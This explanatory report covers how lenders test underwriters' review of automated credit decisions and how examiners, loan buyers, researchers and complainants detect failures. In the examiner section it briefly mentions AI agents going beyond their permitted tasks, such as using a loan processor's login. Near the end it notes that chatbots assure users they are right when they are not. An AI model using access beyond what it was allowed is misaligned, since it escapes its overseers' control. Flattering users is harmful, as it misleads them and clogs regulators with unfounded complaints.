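A lender should decide in advance what result will make it act, because managers under pressure to process loans can always find a reason to wait for more data. Fannie Mae requires such a standard for loan quality. Its *Lender Quality Control Programs, Plans, and Processes* (2025) tells lenders to set a target, as low as reasonably possible, for the share of loans with defects serious enough to make them ineligible for sale to Fannie Mae. Lenders must compare their results with the target at least every quarter and reconsider the target at least once a year.

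There is no such target for the reviewers' catch rate, so a lender has to choose its own. If it wants reviewers to catch 70% of planted errors, it could investigate whenever they catch 35 or fewer out of 60. A team that really catches 70% would score that low only about 4% of the time, compared with about 92% for a team that had slipped to 50%. The team that caught 33 would be investigated. A higher cutoff would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms.

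The results should go to the underwriting manager and to someone outside underwriting at the same time, because the manager may have set the staffing levels that caused the problem. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC's framework for examiners, a bank may base its thresholds and escalation on how serious the consequences are, how independently the system acts and how quickly it changes. The bank's internal reports may include failed controls and compensation paid to customers.

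Whether to suspend the software depends on what went wrong. If the document reader is misreading pay stubs after an update, the lender can go back to the previous version or have people enter the figures. If the software works but reviewers have stopped reading, switching it off would give the same overloaded people more work. The lender could instead hold refusals until someone has read the file properly, and take on fewer applications or more staff. A US lender can't hold refusals for long, because of the 30-day limit for decisions.

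A lender also needs someone who can stop the system outside working hours without waiting for a committee. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document and test its arrangements for suspending and recovering its more consequential systems. A test may reveal, for example, that the only person with the right password is away.

### Finding the borrowers

Fixing the review doesn't help the applicants it has already failed, so the lender has to use its earlier tests to work out when the review last worked, and list everyone whose application went through after that date. Suppose that for 60 working days, two of the eight underwriters have each signed 30 files a day without reading them. Reviewing those 3,600 files again at 12 minutes each would take 720 hours, or 15 full days for the entire team.

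Starting with the refusals makes sense because those applicants may still need a loan and nobody else is likely to find the mistake. If about 39% of the files were refusals, as at the personal lender, there would be about 1,400 of them, and reading them would take about 280 hours. The lender could then turn to people who received a smaller loan or a higher interest rate than they should have. A random sample can show how common the mistakes were, but it can't identify everyone they affected. Unless software can reliably pick out the affected files, someone has to read every file.

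Someone who did not make the first decision has to take the second look, using the original documents. If the result changes, the lender can reopen the application, correct the notice or refund the extra interest. Some applicants will have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate or lost the house they wanted, and a new offer months later won't make up for that.

In the EU and the UK, the decisions that nobody really reviewed may also count as solely automated, and the refused applicants may have had rights that the lender never told them about.

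If a US lender confirms that a loan it sold to Fannie Mae was ineligible because of a defect, it must notify Fannie Mae within 30 days of publishing the quality control report that includes the loan. Fannie Mae sets no similar deadline for telling applicants that the lender refused them by mistake. A lender that follows only the contract could therefore report its ineligible loans on time but contact wrongly refused applicants last or not at all.

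### Internal audit

Internal auditors check whether the lender's other controls work, and they should not report to the people who run those controls. Underwriting and quality control staff can carry out the tests of the reviewers, while the auditors check that the staff ran the tests honestly and that someone acted on the results.

Fannie Mae requires an independent audit of a lender's quality control to check whether staff follow the procedures and apply their conclusions consistently. The auditors must also assess whether other parts of the business influenced the findings, and put their conclusion in writing. The department that made a loan has a chance to influence the findings because it can dispute a defect before the final report. If quality control staff found defects in 6% of loans and the final report shows 2%, the auditors should read the disputes and check whether the evidence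 justified removing two-thirds of the findings.

Auditors of human review could recalculate the override rates from the raw logs, check whether the planted errors were realistic, and read 30 of the files that reviewers signed off fastest. They should also follow one failed test from the first warning to the last borrower the lender contacted. If a test failed in March and the only response was a reminder email, the lender detected the problem but did not deal with it.

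Freddie Mac's AI rules call for regular internal and external audits, according to Cooley. If Fannie Mae asks about a lender's AI safeguards, test results would convince it more than a policy requiring careful review. Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications* list an update to its AI letter on October 21, 2026, so auditors should work from that version.

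## How do regulators, loan buyers and borrowers find failures?

A lender's own auditors can test only what the lender lets them test. People outside the company sometimes find failures that its staff missed or ignored, but each sees only part of the lending process.

| Who looks | What they can see | What prompts them | What they tend to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank examiners | Almost any record, including refusals | Mostly a regular schedule | Single wrong decisions |
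| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Complete files for loans they bought | Random samples, missed payments, lenders' own reports | Everyone the lender refused |
| Researchers | Millions of mortgage applications | Their own questions | Errors in the recorded data, and loans other than mortgages |
| Applicants, and the authorities they complain to | One decision and whatever explanation comes with it | A refusal that looks wrong | Refusals that look reasonable |

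### What bank examiners ask

Examiners can ask a bank for its policies, logs and models, and for the files of people it refused. They visit most banks every 12 to 18 months, whether or not anyone has complained.

By June 2026, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve had begun asking banks to identify where they used AI in higher-risk work such as lending, according to *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026), a Reuters report in The Daily Record. They asked about human oversight, who had the authority to intervene, and whether the bank had a "kill switch" to shut a system down. They also asked whether vendors and their subcontractors met the bank's own standards, and how the bank would stop using a vendor after a security breach. One source said AI now came up in every examination.

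The report relies on three unnamed people, because examinations are private. The Federal Reserve declined to comment and the OCC did not respond. The three said examiners were gathering information, not telling banks what they could and couldn't do.

Examiners were especially concerned about AI tools that go beyond their permitted tasks or data. Their questions could therefore reveal that an agent is using a loan processor's login, if the bank knows about it. They could also reveal that nobody on the night shift can stop the system. But a bank can answer all of these questions well while its underwriters sign files without reading them. To find that out, an examiner would have to check the review logs or have someone decide a sample of files again.

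Some of this was preparation for uses that were still rare. Goodwin reports that the OCC, in its spring 2026 risk report, said banks were using generative AI mainly for productivity and customer service but might extend it and agents to "material financial decisions". The OCC also noted that the industry was still working out how to validate such systems. An examiner who asks for proof that a file-summarizing tool works may therefore have no accepted standard for judging the answer.

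Mortgage brokers and lenders that are not banks may face similar questions. In *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (Sexton, 2026), Peter Idziak, a lawyer who advises mortgage companies, says that AI tools now produce a transcript of every call, and that an examiner might ask for all the transcripts and search them with AI. This could reveal cases where a loan officer talked someone out of applying, which outsiders rarely see because there is no application to review.

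### When examiners tested the models themselves

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (January 2025) describes examinations in which the bureau's data scientists analyzed lenders' credit scoring models.

At credit card lenders, the examiners found that Black and Hispanic applicants had disproportionately bad results in approvals and pricing, and that some scoring models contributed. They then tried to build better models while keeping the lender's credit strategy and type of algorithm. To do this, they used freely available software that searches for versions of a model with smaller gaps between groups.

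Suppose a lender's model refuses 30% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. If a search for alternatives finds a version that refuses 30% and 38% and predicts defaults about as well, the lender needs a good reason to keep the first one. For most of the models they reviewed, the examiners found an alternative that appeared to reduce the gaps meaningfully with comparable accuracy. They told the lenders to run their own searches and to document the business need each model served and why they chose it, but did not order them to adopt the alternatives.

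No underwriter could have found this, because someone had to build the better model first. An outside researcher couldn't have found it either without the lender's data and model.

Some models at car lenders used more than a thousand facts about each applicant. CFPB examiners found that the lenders had no adequate process for checking these facts for fair lending risks before putting them into a model. The lenders kept any input that seemed to add accuracy, without measuring how much it added. They also had not checked that their method of choosing the reasons for a denial notice produced the right ones, which is a serious omission when a model has a thousand inputs, many of them related to one another.

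Little of this work will continue at the federal level for now. When the bureau published its findings, the lenders had started to make changes and examiners were still reviewing some of those changes. The bureau has since stopped looking for disparate impact and removed the effects test from Regulation B, so it no longer has a basis for telling a lender to search for a less discriminatory model. The finding about denial notices is less affected, because lenders must still give accurate reasons. The bureau did not name the lenders, so borrowers can't find out whether their own lender was among them or whether it finished making the changes.

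### When a loan buyer sends a loan back

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac check lenders' work by reading the files of loans they have already bought. They pick some loans at random and others because something looks wrong, for example when a borrower stops paying within a few months. Their reviewers check the income documents, the appraisal and the credit report to determine whether the loan met the rules when the lender sold it.

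If the reviewer finds a serious defect, the buyer can demand that the lender buy back the loan. The lender can dispute the finding or supply a missing document, and the buyer sometimes accepts a fee or another arrangement instead of a buyback. If the borrower has already lost the home, the lender may have to cover the buyer's loss.

Repurchases are expensive, and they affect a lender's underwriting department more directly than most regulatory penalties do. Suppose a lender has to buy back a $400,000 loan and can resell it for only $330,000, because interest rates have risen and other buyers know about the defect. If the lender normally earns $2,000 on a loan, its $70,000 loss equals the profit on 35 loans.

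This gives loan buyers a strong influence on how carefully lenders check approvals. If software overstated a self-employed borrower's income, a reviewer who recalculates it from the tax returns will probably notice, even if the borrower is still paying. But once a borrower has paid on time for three years, the lender is usually free of most repurchase demands over its underwriting, though it can still face them over fraud and some other serious problems.

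Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could ask a lender whether the underwriter read the documents, which a defect in the file doesn't show. Their AI rules let them request information about a lender's AI, and Cooley expects them to make AI a new focus of their examinations and enforcement.

It isn't clear how much loan buyers would learn about human review from the audits they ask for. Cooley notes that Freddie Mac wants audits measured against NIST 800-53 and ISO 27001, which are mainly about information security. A lender whose underwriters approve everything could pass such an audit, so a buyer that wants to know about human review would do better to ask for catch rates, the share of errors that reviewers catch.

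Repurchase demands give underwriters another reason to refuse loans, because a bad approval may cost the lender $70,000, while a wrongful refusal loses it only a small profit.

### Comparing the software's recommendation with the lender's decision

Researchers can use mortgage records to study refusals. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most US mortgage lenders to report their applications to the government, including the outcome and the applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. Since 2018, all but the smallest lenders have also had to report credit scores, debt-to-income ratios and the automated underwriting system's recommendation. Researchers can therefore see where a lender's final decision differed from the software's recommendation.

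Anyone can download the public version of these records, but it omits the recommendation and the credit score to protect borrowers' privacy. As Federal Reserve economists, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) had access to the confidential version, which they used in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* The version published in the *Journal of Finance* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2025) has the same main conclusion.

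The researchers studied almost 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019 for ordinary 30-year mortgages. Each had gone through Fannie Mae's system, Freddie Mac's, or the one for loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration. None of these systems may use race, or the applicant's neighborhood as a substitute for it. They counted anything short of a full approval as a "denial" by the system, so the first row below includes applications that the software only referred to a person.

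| | All | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System did not fully approve | 6% | 5% | 14% | 7% | 5% |
| Lender refused | 10% | 8% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Lender and system disagreed | 9% | 8% | 15% | 10% | 8% |

Let h be the share of applications with high-side overrides, where the system approved and the lender refused, and l the share with low-side overrides, where the system did not approve and the lender did. Then h + l is 9%, and h − l is 4%, the difference between the two refusal rates. So h is about 6.5% and l about 2.5%, which means lenders made high-side overrides more than twice as often as low-side ones. Not all high-side overrides were changes of judgment, since an underwriter may refuse a loan the system approved because the appraisal came in low or an employer did not confirm the applicant's job.

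Lenders refused Black applicants about 9 percentage points more often than white ones. Bhutta and colleagues found that the gap shrank to 4.3 points when they compared applicants with the same recommendation from the software. It shrank to 2 points when they also compared people with similar credit scores, debts, incomes and down payments, at the same lender and in the same county and month. The remaining gaps for Hispanic and Asian applicants were about 1 and 1.4 points. A study of Boston lenders in the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points for Black and Hispanic applicants after similar adjustments.

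The data include about 676,000 Black applicants, so a gap of two percentage points amounts to some 13,500 extra refusals in two years. Lenders were more likely to refuse minority applicants whom the software had recommended for approval, and more likely to approve white applicants whom it had not.

Bhutta and colleagues doubt that discrimination explains all of this. Even after the same adjustments, the race-blind software approved Black applicants 1.5 percentage points less often than white ones. That gap must come from information that the software and the underwriters both had but the mortgage records lack, such as applicants' savings.

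They then measured how strict each of the 100 largest lenders was with white applicants. Strict lenders had the largest unexplained gaps for minority applicants, and the most lenient had almost none. This pattern would be expected if strict lenders applied tough rules to everybody and minority applicants fell short of them more often. Lenders may adopt such rules partly because they fear repurchase demands. If so, the loan buyers' checks on approvals contribute to refusals that the buyers' own software did not recommend.

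Even with this explanation, at least ten of the 100 lenders had an unexplained gap of 4 points or more for Black applicants. An examiner with the same data could start with those lenders. Using less human judgment doesn't seem to close the gap either, since it was about 1.9 points larger for Black applicants at online lenders that automate more of the process than at other lenders.

The study cannot detect errors in the applicant data that lenders record. If software reads an applicant's income as too low, the mortgage record shows debts too high for that income, and the refusal looks justified. Bhutta and colleagues checked whether lenders understated minority borrowers' incomes and found no sign of it, but they used a survey of people who had received a mortgage. The main analysis also excludes withdrawn and incomplete applications, which would include files an agent closed too early, and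 it does not test for disparate impact.

### Two unexplained card refusals in Germany

Credit cards have no comparable public records, so outsiders mostly depend on complaints. In two German cases, the people who complained had good reason to be surprised.

In 2023 Berlin's data protection authority (BlnBDI) fined a bank €300,000 after software rejected a customer's credit card application and the bank refused to give an understandable explanation, according to the authority's summary of its year, *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024). Enforcement Tracker, a database of privacy fines, lists the bank as Deutsche Kreditbank and records that the customer had a good credit history and a high income. The fine was more than half of the money the authority demanded from companies that year.

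The Hamburg authority fined a financial company €492,000 in a similar case in 2025. Software had refused card applications from several customers with good credit, and the company did not adequately explain the refusals when the customers asked why (HmbBfDI, *Zwischenbilanz 2025*, press release, 2025). The fine would have been higher if the company had not cooperated.

According to HmbBfDI's annual report, *34. Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz* (2026), the company's answers were so general that the applicants could not follow the decision. The authority wants companies to explain in advance which criteria the software uses, and to tell applicants who ask which factors decided their case. The company and the authority worked out new wording together that will give applicants, including those who never complained, the reasons for a decision while protecting legitimate business secrets.

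Both authorities fined the companies for failing to explain the refusals, not for the refusals themselves, so the fines don't prove that the software was wrong about anyone. The refusals may have had a sound basis that the companies failed to pass on, or they may have resulted from an error like the misread pay stub. A specific answer to the first customer who asked would have shown which it was.

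### The Apple Card complaints

A complaint can also be wrong about the cause. In November 2019, the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that the new Apple Card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit, although they filed joint tax returns. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, reported a similar difference in his household. New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation into Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card.

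The department examined data on nearly 400,000 applicants from New York and published its findings in March 2021. It found no unlawful discrimination against women. Spouses who share their money can still have very different credit records, for instance if only one of them has the mortgage or the older cards in their name. When the department compared men and women with similar records, it found that they had received similar results. It criticized the bank's customer service and its lack of transparency, which had left applicants to guess at the reasons for its decisions.

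Neither Hansson nor the employees who took the complaint could have worked this out from one couple's credit limits. That required the records of every applicant and a regulator with the power to demand them. The complaint was still useful because it led to a public answer, which bank examinations rarely produce.

### What employees and lawsuits can reveal

Lawyers can force a lender to hand over documents and make its employees testify. Lawyers in the Maine foreclosure case used these powers to find that employees had signed affidavits without reading them, which the servicers' internal audits had missed. But someone has to suspect a problem first. Borrowers sued Wells Fargo over its faulty loan modification software only after the bank had disclosed the error.

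Employees can report changes in the lending process that don't show up in any single loan file. Edward O'Donnell, a former executive at the mortgage lender Countrywide, filed a whistleblower suit in 2012 over a program known inside the company as the "Hustle". O'Donnell and the US government alleged that from 2007 Countrywide had stopped using underwriters on many loans that its automated system approved, left the checks to less qualified staff who were paid for volume, and sold the loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

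A jury found the company liable for fraud, and a judge imposed a penalty of about $1.27 billion. In 2016 an appeals court overturned the verdict. It held that knowingly breaking a promise about the quality of loans is not fraud unless the company already intended to break the promise when it made it. A case can therefore fail even if the whistleblower accurately describes how a control was removed. The suit came more than four years after the program began, too late to stop any of the loans.

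### Where nobody is looking

Examination findings are confidential, and banks generally may not reveal them. Banks are franker with examiners when their answers stay private, and news of a minor fault could start a panic. But confidentiality means that other lenders can't learn from a bank's mistakes, and that affected borrowers may never hear of them. It also makes examiners hard to judge, because outsiders can't tell whether they found nothing in a given year or found many problems and settled them quietly.

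Complaints tend to miss errors that applicants don't suspect. The applicants in the German cases had good credit, so a refusal made no sense to them. Someone with a short credit history or a few missed payments would probably have accepted a refusal caused by the same error. Many people also don't know that software is used to assess them. *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, published by datenschutz notizen, reports that the campaign group noyb says individuals are often unaware that companies use their data for credit scoring. In the United States, lenders must give reasons in a denial notice but don't have to mention that a model produced them.

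Even so, more people are complaining. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) received over 4,200 complaints in 2025, about 60% more than the year before. It attributes part of the increase to chatbots, which help people recognize a data protection problem and write to the right office, but also tend to assure users that they are in the right when they aren't. In Hesse, complaints rose 58% to 6,070. The authorities are at their limit, according to heise's *State data protection officers report record complaints and data breaches*, so a well-founded complaint about a loan now has to wait behind many others.

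Nonbank lenders get less attention from federal examiners than banks do. State regulators, whose resources vary, license and examine them. The CFPB can examine them too, but in an April 2025 staff memo it planned to halve its examinations and shift its attention back toward banks. Mortgages remained its top priority, so the cuts probably matter more for other loans.

The retreat from fair lending enforcement makes older evidence less reassuring. Bhutta and colleagues argued that stricter enforcement would do little to narrow the gaps they measured, because most of the difference came from applicants' finances. But they warned that open discrimination might become more common if enforcement weakened, and their data end in 2019. Someone with access to the confidential records could check whether this has happened by repeating the analysis for 2026. Nobody has the records needed for a similar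 analysis of credit cards and personal loans.

These checks could easily miss the applicant whose income was misread. Suppose the lender is a nonbank company that makes personal loans. The OCC does not examine it, Fannie Mae does not buy its loans, and it does not report its refusals under the mortgage disclosure law. Suppose also that the refusal notice gives a plausible reason. Unless the applicant disputes the refusal, the error will probably be found only if a state regulator happens to pull that file or the lender checks a sample of its own refusals.
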